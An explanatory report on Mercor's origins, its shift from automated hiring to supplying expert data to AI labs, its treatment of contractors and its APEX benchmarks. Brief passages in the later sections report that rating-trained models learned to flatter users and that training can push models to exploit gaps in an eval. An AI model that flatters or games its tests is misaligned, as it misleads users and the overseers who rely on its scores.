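# Brendan Foody on how Mercor went from automated hiring to supplying experts to AI labs

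## What was Mercor when it started?

Brendan Foody is co-founder and chief executive of Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits lawyers, doctors, bankers, programmers and other professionals to help train and test AI models. Its best-known customers are frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They buy human data, which includes examples, ratings, tests and scoring criteria that people are paid to produce. Much of it is used in post-training, which shapes how a model answers and acts after it has learned from a large body of text. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. He said its network had more than five million experts and that the company was now selling the same services to businesses outside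 the AI industry. Mercor began in January 2023 as a much smaller business that helped American startups hire programmers, many of them in India.

### The founding story and its versions

Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha knew each other from the debate team at Bellarmine College Preparatory, a boys' school in San Jose. Foody had been running small businesses since eighth grade, when he resold supermarket donuts to classmates. In high school he built websites for startups, with Hiremath's help, and charged a fee for getting them cloud-computing credits from Amazon. Foody and Midha went to Georgetown, and Hiremath went to Harvard. All three were 19-year-old sophomores when they started Mercor.

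In the version now in circulation, the idea for Mercor came from a hackathon in São Paulo. Roytburg (2025), who interviewed Foody for Fortune in *Meet the world's youngest self-made billionaire*, dates it to a few months before the spring of 2023. The founders would match companies with skilled engineers abroad, handle the logistics and take a cut. Quinn's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, a profile for Mercor's investor Felicis, adds that the hackathon lasted three weeks. Quinn says the founders knew of talented engineers at the Indian Institutes of Technology, India's elite engineering colleges, who struggled to find jobs even though American firms wanted their skills. The first customers were friends at Harvard who needed people for projects. Neither writer explains how a hackathon in Brazil led to engineers in India, but a partnership with the code club at the institute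 in Kharagpur may be part of the answer. Foody recalled it in an interview for First Block, a series by the software company Notion. According to the notes published as Deciphr AI's *First Block*, the partnership was "to hire people, build projects and match them with our friends".

Foody's earliest accounts of Mercor's origin don't mention São Paulo. *Introducing Mercor* (Foody, 2024), the launch post of 10 January, named the founders and the dorm rooms but mentioned neither Brazil nor India. A week later Mao (2024), whose startup VectorShift hired through Mercor, posted an AI-written summary of a podcast with Foody. It explained Mercor's origin from the employer's side, saying that hiring and scaling a team was hard and recruiters charged too much. By early 2025 Foody was starting from the worker's side, saying in KTVU's *3 Bay Area high school friends and college drop-outs* that the founders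 "were amazed that these talented people weren't getting job opportunities". In March 2025 Hiremath told the Harvard Crimson's reporter Vijeyasingam, in *Harvard College Dropout's AI-Recruitment Startup Mercor Receives $2 Billion Valuation*, that the three had been running a software development shop, recruiting a team for each order, and noticed that "the magic" was in the people they found.

These accounts fit together easily. Students who built software for other people's startups hired Indian engineers to do it, then realized that the hiring was the part worth selling. More interestingly, the launch post also doesn't mention AI labs, though Foody later said he had met the founding team of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, five months earlier. But there was little reason to mention that meeting in a post aimed at companies looking for programmers, so the omission is weak evidence about what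 the founders had in mind.

### One engineer at $500 a week

Mercor's first client agreed to pay $500 a week for a developer. According to Roytburg, Mercor passed roughly 70% of that, about $350, to the engineer and kept about $150. The share of a customer's payment that a marketplace keeps after paying the worker is its take rate, which was about 30% in this deal. Mercor's mark-up on the engineer's pay, which is easy to confuse with the take rate, was about 43%. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, gives a figure of about 35% for February 2024, calling it a mark-up but comparing it with gross margins in outsourcing. The take rate would be about 26% if that figure is a mark-up, or about 35% if it is a margin.

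Foody often says that the founders took this business to a $1 million run rate with no outside money, and Roytburg puts the time it took at nine months. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so one month with about $83,000 of revenue would be enough. How many engineers that means depends on what Mercor counted as revenue. As an illustration, suppose every placement had the first client's terms and ran all year:

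| What counts as revenue | Revenue per placement per year | Placements needed for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the client pays | $500 × 52 = $26,000 | about 38 |
| Only what Mercor keeps | $150 × 52 = $7,800 | about 128 |

Real placements must have varied in price and length, so neither number is an estimate of Mercor's size in 2023. One other figure leans towards the first row. Conrad, in *Mercor's AI Interviewed 300,000 Job Seekers, Now Valued at $250 Million*, a Forbes article of September 2024, reported $80,000 in profit alongside the first $1 million in revenue. If clients paid $1 million in all, Mercor had about $300,000 left after paying the engineers, and a profit of $80,000 is plausible. If Mercor's own share came to $1 million, three students in dorm rooms somehow spent $920,000. (The comparison is rough, since the $1 million may be a run rate and the $80,000 a running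 total.)

### From WhatsApp to an AI interviewer

In September 2025, Foody briefly described Mercor's start on Lenny's Podcast, in *Why experts writing AI evals is creating the fastest-growing companies in history*. He said the founders hired people internationally, matched them with friends, used large language models to automate the résumé review, the interview and the hiring decision, and reached $1 million. Contrary Research describes a slower move to automation. The founders first paired Indian developers with startups by hand, over WhatsApp and Google Sheets, and built the AI interviewer by mid-2023, when the manual process could not scale.

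Foody doesn't really dispute this. On First Block he said the founders reviewed résumés, held interviews and chose whom to hire "manually" before they automated any of it, and Mao's summary from January 2024 has the same sequence. The podcast version leaves out the manual stage. Contrary's chronology also seems wrong in putting the $1 million and a pool of 100,000 users before the AI interviewer. Three students with a spreadsheet could place 38 engineers, perhaps even 128, but they could hardly have screened 100,000 people. And if the run rate took nine months, Mercor reached it around September 2023, after the interviewer existed. I think the dates best fit a business that started by hand and was partly automated by the time it hit $1 million, though nobody has published how much of the work was automated.

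By 2024 the product worked roughly like this:

1. A candidate uploaded a résumé. Mercor's crawlers added whatever they found on personal websites and on GitHub, where programmers publish code.
2. A language model read the material, as a recruiter would, and used it to prepare questions.
3. The candidate took an AI interview, a video call of about 20 minutes that a language model ran. By Conrad's account, half went on the candidate's experience and half on a case to solve.
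4. A model assessed the answers. Foody said on First Block that it can work from the transcript alone, so that it judges the substance of what people say.
5. The software compared the candidate with every open job on the platform. Foody splits this into two predictions: whether the person would want the job, given the pay, the colleagues and the alternatives, and whether they would do it well. A specialized job could call for a second interview.
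6. The employer, who could also search by typing a plain description of the person wanted, watched the recorded interview and hired with one click. Mercor handled the contract and the payments.

The current process involves more paperwork, according to Contrary Research. Candidates can retake an interview up to three times, and a pass carries over to other suitable roles. Before logging any hours, they go through identity and background checks, sign confidentiality and intellectual property agreements, file a tax form and set up payment.

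### The matching problem

Foody's argument for automating hiring starts from how few options each side of the labor market considers. He said on Lenny's Podcast that a candidate applies to a dozen jobs, and a month later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, he said "a couple dozen". A company considers a fraction of a percent of the people it could hire. Both stop early because people do the matching by hand, and reading résumés and holding interviews takes time. Foody calls this the matching problem. If software could do the work for almost nothing, a company could interview every applicant, and a candidate could apply once and be considered for every job. Everyone would then have a reason to use the same marketplace, which would create a single global labor market.

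The argument needs the matching to be accurate as well as cheap. Foody's own comparison with LinkedIn makes the point: LinkedIn already reaches nearly every company and candidate, yet a profile reveals little about whether someone will perform well in a given job. A firm that ranks ten thousand applicants on a score unrelated to the work is no better off than one that read fifty résumés. (Mercor still needed LinkedIn's reach. Foody acknowledged to Conrad that it recruited there for particular positions, though he said most users came on their own.)

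The economist Tyler Cowen, who hosts Conversations with Tyler, raised another problem with Foody: employers may fall back on personal connections once every applicant has a perfect cover letter and has rehearsed with an AI. Foody agreed that some would. He hoped others would use models with access to a company's past performance reviews, which could show when a recommendation deserves any weight.

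Foody thinks an interview should measure the skills a person will use on the job. He says most interviewers instead have a "vibes-based conversation" about where the candidate grew up and whether they would enjoy each other's company. He would rather set a project and grade it, and let candidates use AI tools, since they will use them at work. He told Cowen that an hour's screen recording of someone building a product with those tools predicts far more than a test that bans them. For jobs with no obvious project, such as communications or legal work at a large company, he would look for similar past roles and talk to the candidate's former colleagues. He distrusts body language because he has marked down awkward people who turned out to be excellent. A 20-minute conversation with a case in the middle falls short of this ideal, but it is closer than a conversation about the candidate's background.

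### Do the interviews predict performance?

Mercor has published no evidence that its predictions beat those of human recruiters. Foody told Conrad in September 2024 that they already did in the company's own tests, and he promised a paper on the method that November. No such paper seems to have appeared. In CNBC's *AI hiring startup Mercor now valued at $2 billion*, from February 2025, he said Mercor was training models to predict job performance "better than a human can". General Catalyst, Mercor's seed investor, repeated the claim the same month in *Our Investment in Mercor* (2025). Neither gave a figure. The tests also may not have measured job performance. Conrad reported that Mercor trained its system on assessments by hiring experts, and a model can match experts' assessments without predicting how well people do at work.

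*The stakes for AI improved recruitment just got raised by a lot* (2024), an article by the recruitment commentator Ross Clennett, quotes a Reddit comment from an unhappy candidate, a lawyer with a mostly corporate background who applied for an in-house corporate job. According to the comment, the AI interviewer asked nothing about corporate law, kept returning to the lawyer's latest job, in housing law, and cut off the answers. The lawyer was rejected the next morning. A single anonymous complaint proves little, but Foody criticizes human interviewers for the same fault, asking questions that have nothing to do with the work.

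Researchers have published more about other companies' systems. *Better Together* (2025) compares skill ratings from the AI interviewer of micro1, a Mercor rival, with those of human experts who watched the same recorded interviews, so it again tests agreement with experts. A larger experiment also looked at how people performed once hired. A team led by the economist Brian Jabarian randomly assigned more than 70,000 applicants to three groups, one of which was interviewed by human recruiters and another by an AI voice agent, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that the people hired after AI interviews performed well in customer service, and that the interviews seemed to draw out information that predicts a good match. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review that appears to cover the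 same experiment, reports a weaker result. Only some of the hires had performance records, and among those the researchers found no meaningful difference. That is decent support for using AI interviews in place of human ones in customer service, but it doesn't support Foody's stronger claim, and it concerns a different product and kind of work.

Foody told KTVU that customers send Mercor records of how their hires perform, and that Mercor uses them to learn which characteristics go with good work. Mercor could probably compare old interview scores with these records to see how well the scores predict performance, but it has not published such a comparison.

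## Why did Mercor start working directly with AI labs?

Mercor spent 2023 placing engineers with startups. By mid-2024 it was supplying people directly to AI developers. Foody usually attributes the change to a meeting with xAI, which bought nothing, and a large order from the data company Scale AI, which ended in complaints about missed pay.

### From xAI to Scale AI

In August 2023 a customer introduced Mercor's founders to xAI's co-founders on a Zoom call about Mercor's Indian engineers. Foody said on Lenny's Podcast that he and his co-founders told the xAI team the engineers were so good at math and coding because they "weren't distracted by all the humanities". The xAI team loved this. Two days later the Mercor founders, still college students, were at Tesla's offices in the Bay Area, meeting xAI's whole founding team except Musk. But xAI was still in pre-training and wasn't ready for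 human data.

Foody says the founders knew from then on that the market was about to change radically. He put it more modestly to Quinn, saying he found it odd that xAI's team wanted to talk to people so much less qualified than the ones they usually met, and took this as a sign that "there was something in the market we had to chase down". Hiremath told Quinn the founders realized almost immediately that the human data market needed a way to assess talent. They spent the next months on a new, faster version of the hiring software that could handle more people. In September, General Catalyst funded Mercor's seed round.

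Early in 2024, Scale AI asked Mercor for software engineers. Scale was one of the few well-known suppliers of training data and was valued at nearly $14 billion. It had grown through crowdsourced labeling, in which many low-paid workers do simple tasks, such as drawing boxes around stop signs. But OpenAI, Anthropic and others were now teaching their chatbots to code, so Scale needed people who could program. Dzieza and Field (2025) report in *Feeding the machine*, an article for The Verge, that Scale asked for 1,200 engineers. Foody says it hired more than 1,000 people through Mercor. Both figures may be right, since the first is the number requested and the second is the number hired.

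Mercor then received a flood of support tickets from people who said they weren't being paid. Foody said the founders felt horrible, because Mercor had referred these people to a reputable company. He also concluded that the established suppliers were "resting on their laurels" and that Mercor could work directly with the labs and treat experts better. It started doing so in May 2024. According to Quinn, its first two direct customers were Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and an unnamed frontier lab. By September 2025, Foody had pinned a post on his X account announcing that Mercor worked with all of the top five AI labs.

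### Where the versions differ

Earlier in the same podcast interview, Foody told the story without xAI or the crowdsourcing company. He said that after "a handful of other things happened", the founders met OpenAI and saw that the market was moving from crowds of low-skilled workers to experienced professionals. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a report for The Verge and New York magazine, gives the shortest account, in which AI developers sent Mercor so many inquiries that it decided to adapt.

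| Account | What turned Mercor toward the labs | How the Scale order came about |
|---|---|---|
| Foody on Lenny's Podcast, early in the interview | Meeting OpenAI | Left out |
| Foody on Lenny's Podcast, later in the interview | The xAI meeting, then the pay complaints | A crowdsourcing company, which he didn't name, came to Mercor |
| Quinn | The xAI meeting, then the pay complaints | Mercor struck a deal with Scale to reach the labs |
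| Dzieza and Field | Scale's order, then the pay complaints | Scale approached Mercor |
| Dzieza | Many inquiries from AI developers | Left out |

The accounts agree best on the Scale order. Three of them describe a request for a thousand or more engineers, missed pay and a decision to go around the middleman. Foody didn't name the company on the podcast, but the details match. All three accounts probably rely on the founders' memories. Some outside support comes from Handshake, a job site for students and recent graduates. According to Dzieza and Field, its chief executive, Garrett Lord, noticed the market changing in 2024, when established data suppliers asked Handshake for experts.

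There is less evidence for the xAI meeting. Foody and Hiremath seem to be the only people who have discussed it publicly, and only they can say what they concluded from it. Foody's account of meeting with OpenAI is even vaguer, with no date or place. He may have shortened the story because the host had asked about the state of the market. OpenAI could also be the frontier lab that Quinn doesn't name, in which case the meeting belongs near the end of the sequence, when Mercor was already looking for direct customers.

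The accounts also differ on how much the founders foresaw. Foody told Quinn that teaming up with a company already supplying the labs had seemed "more efficient". On that account, the founders wanted to reach the labs after meeting xAI and planned the Scale deal as a first attempt to do so through a partner. In Dzieza and Field's version, Foody had heard about growing demand for specialized data work, but Scale's order made him suspect a larger change in the industry. Both could be true if Scale asked and the founders already had a reason to say yes. Foody's wording fits the second version better, because he told the podcast's host that the experience with the crowdsourcing company was when "we really knew that there was an enormous amount of demand".

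Mercor's revenue also points to the spring of 2024. According to Lenny's Podcast, its run rate grew from $1 million to $500 million in 17 months. Quinn dates the $500 million to September 2025, which implies a run rate of about $1 million in April 2024. But Mercor had probably first reached $1 million around September 2023, so it had hardly grown in seven months, whatever the founders had understood at Tesla's offices. Foody recalls that the run rate was still $1.5 million when he was talking to Benchmark, the venture firm that led Mercor's next funding round. He promised Benchmark $50 million by the end of the year and says Mercor got there within two weeks of the date.

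The low figure for April is odd if Scale had just hired more than 1,000 people through Mercor. At the first client's price of $500 a week, 1,000 engineers would bring in $26 million a year. Perhaps Scale paid the engineers itself and gave Mercor only a modest fee, which fits Foody's remark that Mercor had "referred" them. That would also explain why Mercor was getting complaints about wages it didn't owe. Or the work may have ended by April.

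The many inquiries in Dzieza's version may describe what happened next, when Mercor quickly signed up the other major labs. Labs did approach staffing companies. Turing, another staffing agency, moved into training data after OpenAI contacted it in 2022, a year before Mercor's founders met xAI.

### Scale's side

Scale doesn't seem to have answered the specific charge about the engineers' pay. Its spokespeople tend to respond to rivals who criticize the company by criticizing them in return, and Dzieza and Field report that one spokesperson accused Foody of seeking publicity.

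Other workers have made similar complaints in court. Clarkson Law Firm filed a class action against Scale in California in December 2024. The suit alleges that Scale deliberately misclassified workers as independent contractors and broke the state's minimum wage law. A worker in New York brought another wage case in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. On the same day, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into the company. By March 2026 Scale was settling, Dzieza reported. The lawsuits make Foody's story easier to believe, though they don't prove that Scale failed to pay the engineers Mercor found.

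On 3 September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, who had been Scale's head of engagement management before joining Mercor, in federal court in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025), Scale alleges that Ling copied more than 100 customer strategy documents and other files to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor. It also alleges that Ling met Foody while still working at Scale, and that other Mercor employees discussed Scale's strategies and products with Ling.

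In TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*, Mercor replied that it had hired many people from Scale but had "no interest in any of Scale's trade secrets" and was deliberately running its business differently. Ling had told Mercor about old documents in his personal drive. Mercor said it had never opened them, was investigating, and had offered six days earlier to have Ling destroy them.

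The suit was still going in December 2025, according to Dzieza and Field. Law360's case-tracking page, *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025), lists no news coverage after September 2025. There seems to be no public report of a ruling, settlement or dismissal, so the case may still be open. It has little bearing on why Mercor went to the big labs in 2024, because it concerns how Mercor competed in 2025, when those labs were already its customers.

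### Foody's lesson about demand

Foody told Lenny's Podcast that he had spent a lot of time trying to force product-market fit, which means having a product that customers really want. When he used to ask why the time was right for Mercor's product, his answer was that software could now review résumés and conduct interviews. But recruiting was an old, fairly stagnant market full of established competitors, while the AI labs were a new market where some of the richest customers in the world would pay whatever it took to improve their models.

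Foody advises founders to find a customer who is "surprisingly easy to sell into", has a serious problem and can keep buying more. He doesn't think a business will become huge if each additional customer is extremely hard to win. He said Mercor had gone a year and a half with nobody in sales or marketing, relying on word of mouth. He also thinks founders should be stubborn about how they expect the world to change but open-minded about what their company does in response. His own view of the labor market stayed the same when Mercor changed customers.

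The advice fits the Scale order better than the xAI meeting. Scale wanted a thousand engineers. xAI's founders were enthusiastic but didn't buy anything, and a startup that mistook their enthusiasm for demand could have waited a long time for a sale.

Following the easiest customers is also risky because there may be only a handful of them. Foody has compared Mercor's reliance on a few buyers to that of the chipmaker Nvidia, which gets 61% of its revenue from four customers. Dzieza and Field compare Mercor to Appen, an Australian data company that got 80% of its revenue from five clients and whose market value fell from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to under $130 million. Scale also lost customers in June 2025, when Meta took a 49% stake in it and rival labs left.

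### How Mercor has treated its experts

Foody said Mercor could preserve "the dignity of the experts", pay them extremely well and avoid the middlemen by working directly with labs. He has made the same point against Scale, saying on a podcast that treating phenomenal people incredibly well matters most in this market.

At first Mercor seems to have lived up to this. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers, some of them at other companies. Those who joined Mercor during its early recruiting push said they were treated well, with better pay than elsewhere and human supervisors they could take questions to. But nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to said that as projects went on, the demands grew, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell. One retail expert's target fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. A writer Dzieza calls Katya moved to a harder version of an earlier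 project for $8 an hour less.

The clearest case is a project for Meta, in which about 5,000 people tagged the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour. In early November 2025, Mercor announced that the project was ending because of "scope changes". It then invited the workers to a new project, Nova, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour. Mercor had also removed their direct messages and most of their chat channels, including the one for support. Wilkins also reported in *Short Changed* that Mercor was ending thousands of contracts and restarting the work at much lower rates.

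The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at $16 if they wanted to.

Workers also described close monitoring. Mercor had them install a program called Insightful, which recorded what they did on their computers and showed a prompt asking whether they were working if they stopped typing for a few minutes. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. A television producer whom Dzieza calls Chris started switching it off to read instructions. He also kept working unpaid when a task ran over the target time, because people who admitted to going over had disappeared from the project. Data companies say they need such software to count hours accurately and to catch people using AI, which would spoil the data they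 sell. AI use is a real problem for them. The retail expert told Dzieza that after Mercor cut the time allowed, she had turned off Insightful and asked chatbots for help.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that the work is project-based contracting, which can extend, pause or end at any time as the client's needs change. She said many of the complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. That is a fair answer to some of the complaints. Labs order data in batches, wait to see how it affects the model and then often change their instructions, so a supplier can't promise steady work. But Hagberg's answer doesn't explain why the same job should pay 24% less a few days later, or why anyone should feel they have to work off the clock.

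People who talk to a reporter about their employer may be unhappier than the rest, and some of Mercor's experts do well. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Moneywise's *Workers are treated like cattle*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says Mercor paid contractors more than $2 million a day. Mercor says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, which would make the average roughly $470 a week, or about five hours at the $95 median rate that Foody gave in 2025. This estimate is rough because the payment and worker figures may come from different months, and Quinn later put the payments at more than $4 million a day. Still, it suggests that experts can have high hourly pay but a modest and unpredictable income.

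Former managers at data companies told Dzieza that this often happens. A new company attracts workers with better treatment, then squeezes them as it competes for a few very large contracts. From the experts' point of view, Mercor took Scale's place as the middleman when it cut Scale out. It now had to deal with the same changing orders and passed much of the uncertainty on to the workers.

Workers filed three class actions against Mercor in the six months before March 2026. The central question is whether they are really independent contractors, and the workers argue that Mercor had "extraordinary control" over them. In California, employees are entitled to the minimum wage, overtime and breaks, but contractors are not, so the answer could decide whether Mercor was allowed to pay $16 an hour there. One of the lawsuits, filed in December 2025, alleges that a man accepted a project and only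 then learned he would have to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. He risked losing access to the platform if he dropped out.

A larger case followed in Texas on 8 May 2026, alleging that Mercor had misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, a private process outside the courts (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). No decision on that request seems to have been published. Mercor also faces claims over contractors' personal data. By 22 April, Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, had counted at least seven class actions filed in the weeks after a data breach in March.

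## Why did Foody think labs needed experts, and what do the experts produce?

Foody sees Scale's order for engineers as part of a larger change in what AI labs were buying. He argues that the labs have gone from needing crowds of workers to needing experts.

### From crowds to experts

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody dated the start of this market to 2020. At first, crowds of workers wrote sample answers for models to imitate, or picked the best of a few responses. The work took little skill, because anyone could see what early models got wrong. On Lenny's Podcast, he described the workers as people who could write "barely grammatically correct sentences".

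As the models improved, labs needed people who were still better than the model at the task, and each new model left fewer of them. Anyone can spot a garbled sentence, but it takes a lawyer to notice that a fluent contract edit leaves out an important protection. Foody doesn't think a model can reliably find its own mistakes, and he compares having it check its own work to asking people to grade their own homework. He makes an exception for math, where software can confirm the answer, and a partial one for cybersecurity, where one AI agent can attack while another defends.

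The labs' problem therefore changed from recruiting large numbers of workers to finding and vetting the right people. That suited Mercor, whose software already interviewed and ranked applicants. It had assessed 468,000 applicants by February 2025, according to Contrary Research. Foody said the labs "actually need a labor marketplace", plus some project management and software.

Dzieza and Field give a similar account, but add that models trained on people's ratings learned superficial tricks, such as telling users they had made an excellent point. When experts did the rating, the answers often just sounded more expert. So besides hiring experts, the labs had to change the task from picking the better answer to spelling out what makes an answer good.

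Foody's version also leaves out a stage. According to TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025), Mercor's early work centered on elite academics, and the bankers and doctors came later. TBPN Digest's *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025), a summary of a June 2025 interview, reports that Foody described a move from academics to working professionals as still under way.

Vetting matters even more if a few experts produce most of the improvement in a model. Foody said on Lenny's Podcast that this is often true of the top 10% when Mercor hires 100 people. If those ten people produce half the improvement, each contributes, on average, nine times as much as each of the other ninety. No public data support the claim, and Foody's only support for it was that companies work the same way. A lab could test it by training copies of a model with and without the top group's work.

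Mercor also has to pick the ten in advance, or a customer must hire all 100 and sort them afterwards. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mercor chose experts for a test of its own. Candidates had a 30- to 45-minute interview and then a paid assessment of one to two hours, in which they wrote the same kind of material they would write on the job. Mercor still dropped some of the chosen experts during the project.

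### What the experts produce

Experts produce four main kinds of human data. A lawyer working on contracts might do any of them:

| Kind of data | What the lawyer does | How the lab uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers (supervised fine-tuning) | Edits a contract the way the model should | Trains the model to imitate the edit |
| Preference ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback) | Compares two edits by the model and picks the better one | Trains a second model to predict such choices, then rewards the first model for answers the second one favors |
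| Rubric | Lists what a good edit must do and how much each item counts | Scores as many of the model's attempts as it likes |
| RL environment | Designs a realistic case file, with tasks and ways to check them | Lets the model practice the tasks and rewards success |

Foody told Conversations with Tyler that data for measuring success is the most valuable kind, because a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the scores. Rubrics are one form of this data, and people who write them told Dzieza and Field that writing one can easily take 10 hours or more. Labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. To cover consulting, Foody would start by listing every industry a firm serves, then every type of consulting it does there, then every type of report.

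An RL environment has three parts, which Foody calls worlds, apps and tasks. In his legal example, lawyers from top firms write a scenario based on a real project and outline the messages and files that go with it. AI models help fill in the documents, and copies of Google's office programs display them. A task might be to find a shipping company's maximum liability under a particular law, with the relevant facts scattered across the files.

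### One rubric, used twice

In an invented example, a hospital is buying software and wants a model to edit the vendor's draft contract in the hospital's favor. A lawyer writes a rubric with four items, worth 10 points in all, and another model checks two edits against it.

| Criterion | Weight | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the vendor liable for losses from a data breach | 4 | 0 | 4 |
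| Removes the vendor's right to raise prices mid-contract | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cuts the notice for cancelling from 180 days to 60 or fewer | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Leaves the agreed payment dates alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **6 (60%)** | **7 (70%)** |

Edit A meets more of the criteria, but Edit B wins because it contains the protection that the lawyer thinks matters most.

The lab first uses the rubric as an eval, which tests models without changing them. Suppose A came from its current model and B from a possible replacement. The new model is 10 points ahead on this contract, but the lab would look for a similar lead on many other contracts before trusting the result.

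The lab can also use the rubric as a training reward. In this case, a single model writes both edits. In one common method, the training software compares each score with the group average. The average here is 65%, so A is 5 points below it and B is 5 points above. The software adjusts the model to make edits like B more likely and edits like A less likely, then has it try again. In practice the model would make many more attempts, perhaps 100.

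If every attempt gets the same score, this method gives the model nothing to learn from. Foody's rule of thumb is that the model should fail a good training task on its first try but solve it once or twice in 16 attempts.

Foody says an eval and an RL environment differ mostly in how the lab uses them. Still, a lab shouldn't train on the contracts it tests with, because the model could learn the answers to those contracts without getting better at others.

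In the one real result Foody has given, Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open model, on 1,800 professional tasks using about $500,000 of computing power, and the model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Foody didn't say whether the test included any of the training tasks. But he said the model also improved on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, so it probably learned more than the answers to its training tasks.

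### The "era of evals"

Foody's pinned X post about Mercor's customers ended with the slogan "We are entering the era of evals." He had made the full argument that June in *Welcome to The Era of Evals* (Foody, 2025), where he wrote that reinforcement learning was becoming so effective that models would be able to master any test. He concluded that the main obstacle to using AI agents throughout the economy was a shortage of tests for the work people wanted done.

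"If the model is the product, then the eval is the product requirement document," Foody said on Lenny's Podcast. A product requirements document sets out what software must do before engineers build it. An eval likewise gives researchers a target, and they run dozens of experiments to raise the score. Foody added that a lab can also show customers the results to help sell the model. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer who finds a gap in the requirements can ask what the customer meant, while training can push a model to exploit a gap in the eval.

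Mercor has since tried to measure the shortage in *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which matched 29 AI benchmarks to 923 occupations and found that only 208 of the occupations had a task with at least five test questions. The map supports Foody's case, but it covers only benchmarks chosen by Mercor, which sells evals.

### From academic tests to APEX

Foody told Cowen that researchers had focused on academic tests, such as Olympiad math and PhD-level science questions, that were "wholly disconnected" from what customers wanted. Mercor's alternative is APEX, the AI Productivity Index, which first came out in September 2025 and covers four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, associate at a large law firm and primary care doctor.

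Mercor first surveyed hundreds of experts about how they divide their time between research, analysis, client meetings and other work. Foody uses time as a stand-in for economic value, since salaries pay for it. Experts then wrote tasks and rubrics to match how that time was spent. For the first version, 76 experts wrote 200 cases, with about 29 criteria per case. In a published banking example, the model receives a spreadsheet and must calculate investors' returns from buying a heating and cooling wholesaler under two scenarios. The rubric has ten criteria, each a number with a narrow accepted range.

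In October 2025 Foody told Cowen that GPT-5 had scored 64%. This means it met 64% of the criteria on average, not that it could do 64% of the work. Cowen objected that a model may excel at single tasks and still be unable to switch between them as a worker does. Foody agreed that models struggled with long tasks and with using several tools, but said he would be shocked if they weren't "enormously capable" at both within six to twelve months.

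*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test in January, with 480 tasks that agents must complete using files and office software. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) replaced it in September with 240 revised tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* has the newest scores, from November 2026.

| Test | Date | Top model | Score | Measure | Source |
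|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX, 400 cases | November 2025 | GPT-5 | 67.0% | Average share of criteria met | Bencheck and colleagues |
| APEX, 400 cases | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 81.1% | Average share of criteria met | Mercor |
| APEX-Agents, 480 tasks | January 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | Tasks fully correct on one attempt | Vidgen and colleagues |
| APEX-Agents, 240 tasks | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | Tasks fully correct on one attempt | Bennett and colleagues |
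| APEX-Agents, 240 tasks | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% | Apparently the average share of criteria met | Mercor |

The agent scores don't form a single trend. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* explains that the current leaderboard uses the average share of criteria met, which gives credit for partly correct work. The September revision clarified the tasks, which raised scores overall. Mercor also published the original tasks with their rubrics and answers, so later models may have trained on them.

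Even so, the improvement is large and came faster than Foody expected. In *AI agents failed at real-world consulting tasks*, a news report from early 2026, he predicted a success rate of around 50% by the end of the year. Gemini 3.5 Flash later reached 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards*. In an outside run of the test, Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, the same model scored 47.1% and Qwen4 Max led with 59.1%.

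The best models score lower on other legal tests. The top score for corporate law on APEX-Agents is 76.7%. On a test of 1,749 legal tasks by Harvey, a legal AI company, the best model fully completes 27.4%. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* credits another test, RedlineBench, to the legal startup Crosby and Mercor's rival micro1. RedlineBench covers the kind of contract editing in Foody's favorite example, and the best model scores 49.5%.

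Foody also said in the 2026 talk that most people say 60 or 70% of their work tasks involve other people, but that perhaps 1% of evals measure that kind of work.

### What the experts earn

Foody said on Lenny's Podcast that Mercor's median pay rate was $95 an hour, with some experts earning up to $500, while crowdsourcing companies often paid an average of about $30. He attributed the gap to who does the work, saying that a company paying $30 might get an undergraduate, while Mercor was hiring bankers, consultants and software engineers.

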